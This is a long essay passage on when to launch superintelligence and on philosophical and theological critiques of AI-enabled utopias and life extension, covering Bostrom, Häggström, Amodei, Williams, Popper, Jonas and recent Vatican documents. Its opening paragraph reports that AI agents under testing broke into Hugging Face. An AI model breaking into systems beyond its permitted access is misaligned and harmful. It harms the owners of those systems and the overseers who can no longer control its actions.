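Bostrom's advice to pause late assumes that a system is safe to study before launch, since in his main models all the danger from AI comes at launch. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a more capable system might do far worse during the pause. Somebody also has to be in a position to pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its own lead this way, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

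### Which assumptions matter most

The formula shows that the result depends less on the choice of 1,400 years than some readers suspect. The table below starts from the example with a 50% risk and changes one input at a time.

| Assumption changed | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 9.5 |
| Unlimited life after the launch | 20% | 9.2 |
| 60 years of life after the launch | 7% | 20.1 |
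| 80 years of life without superintelligence | 10% | 15.6 |
| 10 years of life without superintelligence | 50% | 0.1 |
| Risk falls at 1% a year | 69% | 0 |
| Risk falls at 50% a year | 5% | 4.8 |

Once superintelligence offers many centuries of life, adding more hardly affects the best time to launch it. People who could live longer would lose more if the launch failed, but they would also lose more by dying before it. The best time depends much more on how the current death rate compares with the speed at which the risk of a failed launch falls. Nobody knows how fast that risk would fall, or even whether it would fall steadily.

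The table also shows why people could reasonably disagree even if they accepted the same forecast and thought only of themselves. Someone with ten years left to live would want the launch almost at once, while someone with 80 years left would want to wait more than 15 years.

Better medicine would give everyone reason to wait longer for superintelligence. Critics complain that Bostrom does not estimate how likely narrower AI or ordinary research is to slow ageing before anyone builds a superintelligence. He did model a case in which death rates fall sharply as soon as AGI exists. In that case, the best pause was only moderately longer with a 3% discount rate, but some pauses were much longer with a rate of 1.5%. In an online discussion of the paper, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting, but said that it had been slow so far.

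The analysis counts only people alive now, and even a limited concern for future people would change the result considerably. One reader suggested a rough test that assumes people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 50% risk, they could then wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 7%.

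### Consent, descendants and unequal gains

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but launching advanced AI would expose everyone to the risk. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a risk. He doesn't ask for unanimous agreement, since that would amount to a ban.

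No hospital would let a dying woman choose an operation that had a 19% chance of killing everyone else in the building, even if she were certain to die without it. This is a reply to the objection she could make that a healthy majority has no right to keep her from the only treatment that might save her.

Häggström also doubts that most people want what the calculation assumes. He guesses, without citing a survey, that most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, an early launch, supposedly for people's own good, would impose a trade that most of them would refuse.

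Many people would refuse because of their children. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out. A grandmother may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for her sake. His argument is reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover the wish to have descendants or the wish for humanity to continue, since no unborn person has an opposite wish that could cancel these.

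In the online discussion, Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but thought that the wish for the world not to end belonged in an impersonal analysis. Critics replied that the people with these wishes are alive now, so an analysis of their interests should include those wishes. Bostrom also pointed out that governments do far more for present citizens than for people who might exist in later ages, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

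The calculation also assumes that a successful launch gives everyone a longer life. If only 1% of people got 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 53.6 years, so launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk was below about 25%. Yet 99% of people would run that risk without gaining any years. Bostrom leaves most questions about who would benefit outside the scope of his paper, but his argument about the worst off depends on them, because the poor have more to gain from an early launch only if they receive the treatments.

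Other critics fear that a few powerful people would use the machine to dominate everyone else forever. In the launch condition, the worst outcome is death, which counts as zero further years of life. If some failures would be worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower than the formula implies.

Another reader observed that the same arithmetic would favour killing 97% of people for certain if the remaining 3% could then live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis. He added that killing people by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the consequences were equally good. There may well be a difference, but it is smaller than he implies, because launching a machine with a known 19% chance of killing everyone is also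 a deliberate choice.

Bostrom says that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as a possible part of a more complex moral view, or as one faction in a "moral parliament", in which each plausible theory gets some weight. He also writes that the paper's analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a deniability clause. He thinks it lets Bostrom fall back on the claim that he was only doing a calculation, while policymakers may take the conclusion as a reason to hurry.

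This complaint has some force, because "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is practical advice, even though Bostrom qualifies it carefully. But philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully share, and Bostrom did much the same for the impersonal view in 2003. Someone who gives weight to both views still needs a way to combine them. Bostrom had planned to analyse the timing from the impersonal side as well, but he says in a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he may never do so.

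## Descriptions of utopia and the philosophical case against them

Bostrom's timing calculation represents life after a successful launch by its length and a number for its quality. He and others have also tried to describe what that life would contain, usually while denying that they were planning a utopia. Some philosophers doubt that such a life would be worth having, and others think that even aiming for it is dangerous.

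### What the good outcome is said to contain

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes in the voice of a future person who hopes the reader will become them. The letter writer calls for three transformations. The first is to secure people's lives against disease and ageing, and in time to move their minds to "more durable media". The second is to expand their minds beyond those of any human genius. The third is to remove the sources of suffering in the brain and cultivate well-being there. The letter writer asks readers to recall the best moment of their lives, then says it is no closer to life in utopia than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun.

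If that is true, nobody alive can judge whether the offer is good. The letter writer offers no blueprint or timetable and denies that utopia is a form of social organisation. He fears that the pursuit of it will "bring out the worst in you", and advises people to go easy on "paradise-engineering" until they have the wisdom to do it right. But he also says that guilt, in utopia, is the knowledge that people could have created it sooner, which would give a reader who believed him a reason to hurry.

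Yudkowsky's Fun Theory is more concerned with everyday life. *Original Sequences*, a catalogue of his essays, lists 26 under that heading, most of them from December 2008 and January 2009. He thought utopian writers should describe an ordinary day long after the relief of arriving has worn off, when people should still have hard problems, new things to learn, bodies and senses to use, and work whose outcome depends on their own strength. He condensed the essays into 31 pieces of advice for authors and futurists, which he did not mean as a specification for a machine. One of the essays is a short story, "Failed Utopia #4-2", in which an AI with a long list of safeguards moves the men to Mars and the women to Venus and gives them ideal new partners.

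In "Amputation of Destiny", Yudkowsky objects to the Culture, the rich and peaceful society in Iain M. Banks's novels, because its machine Minds surpass its people so far that they are no longer the main characters in their own history. Amodei praises the Culture's values at the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what AI could achieve if everything goes right. Both men want to cure ageing, but they disagree about whether a good future can include such Minds.

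Amodei's account is the most concrete of the three. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, reduce cancer by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to 150.

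He bases his forecast on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that the skill is scarce. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once. He concludes that AI could make them at least ten times as fast. He does not expect a hundredfold speedup, because experiments on cells and animals take a minimum amount of time however clever the experimenter is.

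This is a reasonable case for faster laboratory science, but a weak one for the doubled lifespan. Amodei calls 150 years "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. He admits that that rise came from preventing premature deaths, mostly in childhood, and that slowing ageing is a different problem. He also cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%. Even if they lengthened the average human life by the same proportion, it would rise from 75 years to only 94 to 113.

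Amodei calls all of this guesswork. He dislikes AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation" and thinks it is dangerous to describe practical goals in religious terms. He is confident mainly about medicine. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, and says his ideas for better government "may be unrealistically utopian".

### When nothing needs doing

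In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people have built superintelligence safely and used it well. In this "solved world", no practical purpose requires human effort, and people can alter human nature as they like. He asks what would then give life a point.

The central distinction in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is between shallow and deep redundancy, according to a review by the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024). Under shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope with that by developing a culture of leisure that teaches them to enjoy sport, conversation, nature and the arts. Under deep redundancy, effort outside work loses its purpose too. Nobody needs to exercise because tiny robots condition the body during sleep, and nobody needs to study because AI can edit knowledge into the brain. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that parents might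 slightly harm their child whenever they did the parenting themselves, because a machine would do it better.

Bostrom told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), that practical necessities are like an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He has five answers to the worry that people without one would turn into contented blobs:

1. Pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress.
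2. Experience texture, meaning the content that comes with the pleasure, such as the contemplation of beauty or the understanding of a truth.
3. Activities that people value for their own sake.
4. Artificial purpose, meaning goals that include a limit on the means. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but the goal is to get it there with a club.
5. Sociocultural entanglement, meaning purposes that arise because other people care who does something. A family that left its traditional rituals to robots would not have kept up the tradition.

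He also hopes for "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He thinks people hardly notice these now because stronger concerns hide them, as daylight hides the stars.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, reads the answers as replies to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. He finds the last kind of answer gimmicky, because someone could give a friend a purpose by pledging to be sad unless the friend climbs Everest. That example sounds contrived, but most cases are not. If a bride wants her brother to write his own wedding speech, he has a real reason to write it, however good the AI's version would be. Such purposes become contrived only if people adopt wishes to keep one another busy.

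Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists could calculate from someone's genes and training exactly how much they could lift, the winner of a weightlifting contest would be whoever had missed the fewest training sessions. If everyone had a robot body, the richest competitor would win. His favorite idea is one Bostrom mentions almost in passing, of zones without rescue machines, where a climber who falls really dies. Removing that part of the utopia would give effort a point again.

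The German philosopher Hans Jonas had already attacked artificial purpose in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He was responding to the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, who hoped that hobbies would become people's true occupation once machines did the work. Jonas replied that a hobby refreshes people because it isn't their occupation. He argued that a hobby that fills people's days loses its spontaneity and, because nobody needs the result, its connection to reality. Agatonović (2025) raises the related concern about *Deep Utopia* that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation.

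Amodei is less worried. He observes that hardly anyone holds the top spot in any field, and that few people seem to mind. He enjoys swimming and video games, and thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships. This is a good answer to shallow redundancy. But Bostrom's example of parenting also concerns relationships, and the reply to it depends mainly on the fifth answer. A child who loves her father prefers him to a better substitute, though a child raised by the substitute might not.

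Bostrom must also answer theories that say a meaningful life requires more than enjoyment. Hammerton reports that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, people must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Redundant people could not do that. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good isn't enough, and offers a theory of meaning on which it can be enough. Hammerton finds this theory plausible but objects that Bostrom does not defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also does not say how much pleasure and beauty would make up for a given loss of meaning, so a reader who thinks being needed matters a great deal has little reason to change their mind.

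### Williams on the tedium of endless life

Bernard Williams, who defended loyalty to humanity, doubted instead that an endless life would be worth living. His example in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) comes from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir that keeps her at the age of 42, and she is now 342. She has grown cold and bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened. She refuses to take the elixir again.

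Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. Some desires assume the person will be alive, as when someone who expects to be here next winter wants a warm house. Others, which he called categorical, give a person a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to finish a book or bring up a child. He argued that endless life is worth wanting only if I am still the person living it and that life is suitably related to the aims for which I now want to go on. If my character stays the same, I will eventually use up my categorical desires. If it changes enough to keep supplying new ones, the later life may have nothing to do with my present aims.

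Williams held that death is an evil for anyone who still has categorical desires, so he did not think people should be content to die at 80. His argument therefore does not count against the 150-year lifespan Amodei describes. Whether it applies to the 1,400 years in Bostrom's calculation depends on how quickly people run out of reasons to live, and Williams's example of a fictional opera singer is weak evidence about that.

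John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that some pleasures are repeatable. Good food, sex, music and prayer keep their appeal if people leave enough time between them. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Bostrom similarly says that your 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier. This shows that a very long life need not be miserable. But people mostly want a nice cup of tea if they are going to be alive anyway, so Williams could accept the point and still ask what makes them want to stay alive. Fischer's best answer is that a rich enough mixture of such pleasures is itself a reason to stay alive.

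Bostrom's number looks like a joke about Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), in which a man who lives as software has carved 162,329 table legs. They delight him because he has set up his mind to develop one consuming passion after another. In Fun Theory, Yudkowsky used this character as an example of what to avoid. He wanted people to grow into more complicated pleasures instead of altering themselves to enjoy simple ones forever.

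Bostrom is more tolerant of adjustment. He suggests that if people ran out of art that interested them, they could change what they find interesting and learn to notice finer distinctions. Anyone who takes up birdwatching does this on a small scale. Over thousands of years, the changes could produce a person with entirely different aims, which is the problem raised in the second half of Williams's dilemma. But if that objection means that nobody has reason to want such changes, it goes too far, since children have good reason to grow up.

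In *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, Behrendt (2022) finds another problem in Williams's essay that Williams did not develop: a long-lived person may feel alienated by unwanted changes. If AI transforms society within a decade, this danger seems more pressing than boredom, because people would not have to live for centuries to face it.

Both problems are also less serious if people are free to stop extending their lives. Makropulos could refuse her elixir. If the law let others do the same, Williams's argument would be a reason to expect some people to stop eventually, but not a reason to withhold the extra centuries from those who want them.

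### Popper on blueprints

Even if life in utopia were as good as these writers hope, it might be a bad guide to action. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) against what he called utopian engineering, which starts from a blueprint of the ideal society and works backwards. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning can show people how to reach an end, but no scientific method can settle which ultimate end is right. Those who disagree about the ideal are therefore likely to resort to force.
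2. Rebuilding a whole society hurts many people, so the planners have to ignore a lot of complaints.
3. Planners who ignore complaints can't find out whether the plan is working. And because they have changed everything at once, they can't tell which change did the damage.
4. The work outlasts the planners. If their successors want a different ideal, the earlier sacrifices were for nothing.

Popper preferred piecemeal engineering, in which reformers look for the worst present evils and try remedies small enough to undo. In his lecture "Utopia and Violence" (1947), he added that nobody may treat the misery of one generation as a mere means to the happiness of later ones.

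Popper would have accepted much of Amodei's list, since people can agree to fight cancer without agreeing on an ideal society. Bostrom likewise told Clearer Thinking that getting rid of the bad things might be reason enough to want the future he describes. Popper would object to the means, because building a superintelligence to cure diseases would pursue piecemeal goals through wholesale change. Doctors can test a drug on a few hundred patients and withdraw it if it harms them. But a superintelligence that took over all human work would change every institution at once, and if the control view is right, its makers might never get a second try.

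People who followed Popper's method of fixing present problems in small steps could still gradually hand decisions over to obedient machines, because each step could solve a present problem without looking utopian. To notice what they were losing, they would need some idea of where they wanted to end up.

### Jonas on fear and hope

Jonas meant the original German title of his book, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, as an answer to Bloch's *The Principle of Hope*. He recommended a "heuristics of fear", by which people who can't tell how a powerful technology will turn out should give more weight to the forecast of disaster than to the forecast of bliss. One of his reasons was that modern technology, unlike evolution, takes steps too large to allow for mistakes. Another was that technologies gather momentum, so it may only be possible to correct them early. He concluded that nobody may risk the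 whole existence of humanity for an improvement, though leaders may take great risks to avert an equally great evil.

This rule supports caution about AI if extinction is a serious possibility, even without an estimate of how likely it is. Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a dying heart patient suggests an exception. If everyone is already dying, superintelligence is a rescue, and Jonas allows risks for the sake of rescue. Jonas would answer that humanity survives the deaths of individuals. He thought death makes room for new people, who see the world for the first time, and that a world without death could have hardly any children. The two philosophers disagree about what needs rescuing, and forecasts about AI would not settle that disagreement.

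Yudkowsky and Soares share Jonas's fear, but they want a halt so that humanity can reach a much grander future. Jonas rejected that future too. Bloch had written that the true human being does not exist yet, which Jonas considered a basic error. He thought people have always been fully human, in their greatness and their wretchedness, and need no later perfection to justify them.

Jonas's rule has two weaknesses. It gives no clear advice when every option could end in disaster. For example, a ban on AI might lead to a permanent dictatorship, or people might need the banned technology to stop a plague. Jonas also thought that a well-informed tyranny might be better than a democracy at imposing the sacrifices needed for survival. Popper would have found that as alarming as any utopia, because a ruler trying to prevent disaster can ignore complaints as easily as one trying to build a perfect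 society.

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller examines how hope affects people's reasoning. In "Reinventing Cockaigne" (2012), he argued that transhumanists present their project as rational and scientific while drawing on old dreams of plenty, youth and freedom from pain. Cockaigne was an imaginary medieval land of plenty where nobody had to work. In his view, such images help to make ordinary human life look like something to escape.

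Bostrom brings up Cockaigne himself. He told Clearer Thinking that endless food and rest would have amazed a medieval peasant, but that people with full fridges no longer count them as utopia. His remark shows that an old dream can partly come true, so its age is not a reason to reject it. It also gives Hauskeller some support, because people who got much of what the peasant wanted went on to want something else. When the promised reward is one that nobody can imagine, as in Bostrom's letter, almost any risk can look small by comparison.

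### Aiming at a process

Several writers now say they want a good way of choosing the future and have no particular future in mind. Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity first make itself safe from existential risks. It could then hold a "long reflection" on what it wants, for centuries if necessary, before doing anything irreversible.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse gave a reason for such patience in "No Easy Eutopia" (2025). They argued that a future could have abundance, freedom and peace and still miss most of the value it could have had because of a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. For illustration, if the value of a future were the product of five factors, each at 80% of its best level, the future would have about 33% of the best possible value (0.8⁵). If the factors were averaged instead, it would have 80%. Their conclusion, like Yudkowsky's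 claim that value is fragile, is therefore much stronger on some theories of value than on others.

MacAskill calls the aim he draws from this "viatopia", a condition in which society is on course for a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. It would have a low risk of catastrophe, widely shared power and open argument among people with many different moral views. The writer Calum Chace prefers Kevin Kelly's "protopia", in which life is very good and gets a little better each day. Chace doubts that a solved world is possible, because every problem people solved in the past revealed several new ones. Protopia is closer to Popper's piecemeal method. Viatopia would also require people to refuse some improvements because they would close off possible futures.

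These proposals avoid Popper's first step, since they don't require agreement on an ultimate end, but they don't entirely avoid the others. A long reflection works only if nobody launches a superintelligence or seizes distant resources during it, and somebody would need the power to prevent both everywhere. The people who died while others reflected would also have a complaint. If most pleasant futures lose most of their possible value, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, people may be tempted to overrule that complaint for the sake of the best future. An open process protects people from a blueprint only while they can vote to change the process itself.

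### Which works deserve the charge

Bostrom's letter is plainly utopian in the loose sense of expecting technology to bring a nearly ideal life, and Amodei's essay comes close. Popper's charge of utopianism is more serious because it concerns people who let an ideal justify present harm and can't correct their course. Fun Theory hardly qualifies as utopian, since it offers advice on how to imagine a good day and doesn't commit anyone to building anything.

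Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that *Deep Utopia* isn't "trying to sell utopia", and Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) also finds him fairly cautious about endorsing particular features of one. The book leaves out the practical steps between the present and the solved world. Bostrom hopes that whoever decides about the future will read it first. It could help them choose among good futures, but not decide how much danger to accept on the way.

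The letter is a harder case, but Jonas's complaint about hope fits it better than Popper's complaint about blueprints. The letter contains no plan for Popper to object to. Its warnings are sincere, but it appeals to desire and twice urges readers to "redouble your effort".

Popper's charge fits part of Amodei's essay. For the period when powerful AI arrives, Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies block its adversaries' access to chips, achieve "robust military superiority" and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top, and says the triumph of liberal democracy will take "great sacrifice". The proposal has an ideal end, opponents to overcome and a call for sacrifice, all of which Popper warned about. However, democracies can vote their leaders out, and Amodei calls the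 strategy only his current guess.

Amodei also describes his good world as the place where humanity was "already headed", if only as a statistical tendency. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he later called the passage through powerful AI "inevitable", though he doubted that our institutions are mature enough for it. Popper thought that believing historical change is inevitable discourages people from trying to prevent it. In November 2026, Amodei asked that the US government be able to halt dangerous models. This is evidence that he doesn't act on that belief, since nobody would ask for the power to stop something they were sure could not be stopped.

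## Theological critiques of salvation through technology

Amodei dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets because he thinks they should describe practical goals in practical language. Theologians who criticise transhumanism usually object for a different reason. They think people are right to long for salvation, which for Christians means rescue from sin and death and a share in God's own life, but wrong to expect it from technology. The Catholic Church has argued this at length in three documents published between January 2025 and May 2026.

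### Four responses to finitude

One of them is the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, from March 2026. The commission is a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrinal office. Its president, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, authorised the publication after obtaining Pope Leo XIV's approval, but that doesn't give the text the authority of a papal letter. In section 13, the commission claims that human beings are the only creatures on earth who know they are finite, and that they can respond in four ways:

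1. They can treat finite things as absolute, as if nothing lay beyond them.
2. They can try to escape into a "fictitious infinity".
3. They can try to come to terms with their limits.
4. They can live with the tension between the finite and the infinite, and hope for a fulfilment that comes as a gift.

The commission recommends the fourth. It draws on the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard to link the first two to despair, because each ends the tension by giving up one side of it.

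In sections 14 and 15, the commission describes transhumanism as presumption and posthumanism as escapism. In Catholic theology, presumption is a fault of hope, and one form of it is expecting to achieve by your own strength what only God can give. On this reading, transhumanists are right to hope for endless life but wrong to think they can manufacture it, while posthumanists value the human being so little that they would let it dissolve into human-machine hybrids.

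The charge of presumption fits people who expect literal immortality. It fits Bostrom's calculation less well, because a life of 1,400 years is still finite. Someone who hopes for 150 healthy years may know that they will die, and so may have come to terms with their limits while wanting to extend them. If the third response includes such people, the charge doesn't apply to much of what transhumanists want in practice. "Escapism" is also an odd word for the views of academic posthumanists who want people to admit how much they depend on other creatures, since the commission wants that too.

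Two Vatican departments had already argued in *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) that both movements treat the body as an obstacle instead of as part of the person. The commission agrees, and compares this attitude to Gnosticism, ancient teachings that sought to free the spirit from the material world. The comparison suits mind uploading, but it doesn't suit life extension, because people who want to keep their bodies healthy for another century are unlikely to despise them.

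*Antiqua et Nova* also warns that people could fall into idolatry by turning to AI as something greater than themselves and making it a substitute for God, though they would really be worshipping humanity, "enslaved to its own work". An unbeliever can read this, without much loss, as a warning against placing a kind of trust in AI that no product should be given.

The commission is less convincing about the technology. It ties artificial general intelligence to future quantum processors, which leading companies don't need to train their models. But it describes how people who let their own intelligence weaken might ask AI to manage the problems AI had caused, until nobody could reverse the process. This scenario doesn't depend on theology and is close to the gradual handover Wang warned about.

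### Babel and Jerusalem

Pope Leo devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. An encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching. He published it on 25 May 2026 and presented it himself, which popes seldom do. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah took part in the presentation, according to Wikipedia's article on the encyclical.

In paragraphs 7 to 10, Leo contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The people of Babel build a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, an official returns from the Persian court to a ruined Jerusalem, where families rebuild the city wall together, many repairing the part nearest their own house. Both projects need engineering, but they differ in what the builders want and who takes part.

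This gives people good questions to ask about any AI project, but not a way to tell which kind of project it is. Zuckerberg could say that a superintelligence for everyone lets each household repair its own stretch of wall, while a critic could point to the data centres and call them Babel. Nehemiah's wall also kept people out, and he told hostile neighbours that they had no share in Jerusalem.

In paragraph 107, Leo warns that aligning AI with human values may in practice mean aligning it with values that a few people have chosen. Lewis made the same complaint about his conditioners, and people can share it without believing in God. The complaint is slightly awkward for the Church, which also teaches values that most people had no part in choosing. Leo would answer that the Church received its moral teaching and didn't invent it, but an unbeliever will see the Church as another small group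 promoting its own values.

His remedy is to "disarm" AI. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* quotes him explaining that this means keeping the technology from dominating people, freeing it from monopolies and opening it to debate. The first two aims can conflict, since spreading a superintelligence widely could make it harder to control.

### From perfecting people to discounting the weak

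According to paragraphs 115 to 117, people who set out to perfect humanity begin to see weakness as a defect, and may then come to think that those who remain weak count for less. The commission makes a similar argument in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, asking whether the present human condition would still have "a right to exist".

The last step doesn't follow from the others. Most doctors think blindness is a misfortune without thinking less of blind people. The history of Down syndrome supports this distinction. Far fewer children with the condition have been born in Denmark since it began offering prenatal screening to all pregnant women in 2004. Yet care for people with Down syndrome has improved greatly over the past few decades, and in the United States their life expectancy has risen from about 25 years in the early 1980s to about 60. Screening may still hurt people who take it as a judgement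 on their own lives, but it hasn't led doctors to abandon them.

The commission makes a better argument in section 59, which doesn't rely on contempt. Hospitals, schools and many other institutions exist because people have needs in common. If wealthy people no longer fell ill or needed to learn slowly, they would have less reason to pay for hospitals and schools, even if they wished everyone else well. Sandel's secular argument from giftedness leads to a similar worry. The danger depends on how unequal access to the technology is, so wide access would remove much of it.

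### Which limits should stay

Leo then defends the worth of limits in paragraphs 118 to 122. The National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* notes that he begins with the claim that limits are essential to human identity and experience, which he expects people of any culture to recognise, rather than with the doctrine that God made people in his image.

He accepts technology that relieves suffering, so he needs a way to tell which limits medicine may remove and which should stay. The commission asks almost the same question in section 55, but answers only that people must balance what is technically possible with what is "humanly sensible".

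Bostrom's reply to Sandel and the reversal test count against two obvious answers, keeping natural limits and keeping the normal human range. The most promising test comes from the commission's remark that dependence and vulnerability are part of every human life. Some things people value may depend on limits. Everyone begins as a child who needs care. A being that needed nothing from anybody would have trouble understanding friendship, and one that could not be harmed could not risk its life for someone else.

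Abolishing malaria and dementia would pass this test, and slowing ageing probably would too. A woman who lived to 150 would still have been a child, would still need other people and could still die in an accident. The test counts against invulnerability and total self-sufficiency, which few people are offering. Much of what advocates of the enhancement view recommend therefore passes, including some things the commission seems to dislike.

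Christian hope makes it harder to defend human limits, because the Book of Revelation promises an end to death, mourning and pain. If people need those limits in order to be human, the saved will no longer be human, and if they don't, the limits can't be valuable in themselves. Catholics can reply that limits are good for people on the way to God and no longer needed once they reach him. But then the main objection is to the means by which people hope to overcome their limits, and the argument depends less on the worth of the limits than it first seems to.

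In paragraphs 126 to 128, Leo contrasts technical self-transcendence with grace, God's free help, which nobody can earn or produce. The commission puts the contrast most sharply in section 161, calling deification by God "the exact opposite of transhumanist self-deification". It also borrows the word *transumanar*, which Dante coined in the *Paradiso* for passing beyond the human in God's presence.

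If fulfilment is friendship with God, technology can't supply it, much as a drug might make someone feel loved but can't give them a friend who loves them. This is a good argument against treating technology as salvation, but it doesn't count against living for 500 years, since a person of 500 could need grace as much as anyone. A transhumanist who promises only health and a longer life can accept this argument.

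A reader without faith has to leave out God, but can still accept that some goods, such as forgiveness and being trusted, have to come from others. Bostrom reached a similar idea without starting from theology when he suggested that people in a solved world could still have purposes because others cared who did something.

### The dragon and the lessons of suffering

Bostrom attacked religious acceptance of death in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005). A dragon demands ten thousand people a day to eat, and later a hundred thousand. Nobody can hurt it, so people learn to live with it. Priests comfort the victims with the promise of another life, and the king builds a railway to deliver them to the dragon. Some thinkers argue that the dragon gives life its meaning. Then scientists discover a material that could pierce its scales. At a public meeting, a small boy who lost his grandmother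 to the dragon shouts that it is bad, and the king agrees to pay for a missile. The missile kills the dragon twelve years later, too late to save the passengers on the last train, and the king is ashamed of having waited so long.

The dragon in Nick Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" stands for ageing. Bostrom argues that consolation made sense while nobody could do anything about ageing, but becomes harmful once it keeps people from trying. A Christian can accept more of this argument than Bostrom perhaps expected, because Paul calls death "the last enemy" and Jesus healed the sick without presenting their illness as a lesson.

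The fable is weaker as a guide to AI. Killing the dragon doesn't change the people it used to eat, whereas ageing is part of how bodies work and how one generation gives way to the next. The missile also doesn't threaten the kingdom as a whole. Bostrom mentions a stray one that hits a hospital and kills hundreds, but the tests continue while rescuers are still digging out bodies, and he presents this as seriousness of purpose. Häggström would probably ask whether the patients had agreed to the tests.

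Defenders of limits often add that suffering can teach, and it plainly can, since some people come out of illness more patient or less interested in money. But this would justify preserving suffering only if people couldn't learn the lesson in a less harmful way and the lesson were worth the suffering. Those conditions often aren't met. A two-year-old who dies of malaria has learned nothing, and no decent doctor would withhold morphine to improve a patient's character. If the lessons were a good enough reason to preserve suffering, they would also be some reason to cause it.

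Neither Leo nor the commission goes that far. The commission calls disability "very delicate" ground and says that God does not directly will congenital disabilities, though a disabled life can bring wisdom and beauty. The modest conclusion is that people should relieve suffering where they can and not treat a life that contains it as worthless.

Grief is a harder case because a widow's pain is partly a form of her love for her husband, so a treatment that removed all of the pain might also remove some of the love. Bostrom's letter writer wanted to take the sources of suffering out of the brain, but people might reasonably want to keep this one.

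### Religious defenders of enhancement

The Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought evolution was heading towards God. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he argued that matter had grown steadily more complex and more conscious. He thought human thought now formed a layer around the Earth and would eventually converge on the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. He expected communications and computing machines to help bring this about. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, wrote the introduction to the English edition.

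In 1962 the Vatican warned Catholics about errors in Teilhard's work, though later popes have quoted him warmly. The biologist Peter Medawar had already attacked the science, and evolution does not show the overall direction that Teilhard's theory requires. His theology also gives less support to the idea that humans can save themselves than his admirers sometimes suppose, because in it Omega already exists and draws the world towards itself.

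Ronald Cole-Turner, a Protestant theologian, has argued since the 1990s that God can work through genetic technology as well as through nature. He points out that Christians spoke of passing beyond the human long before transhumanists did. But he sees a difference, since Jesus tells people in the gospels to lose themselves, while advocates of enhancement mostly promise them more of what they already are. The Christian Transhumanist Association is more confident about technology. Its members believe that Christ calls them to work against "illness, hunger, oppression, injustice, and death", partly through science.

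These writers show that grace and technology need not compete. Catholics already believe that God heals through doctors. The commission could reply that the doctor is an instrument and God is the source, but that objection applies only to people who forget the source, and not to transhumanists who pray.

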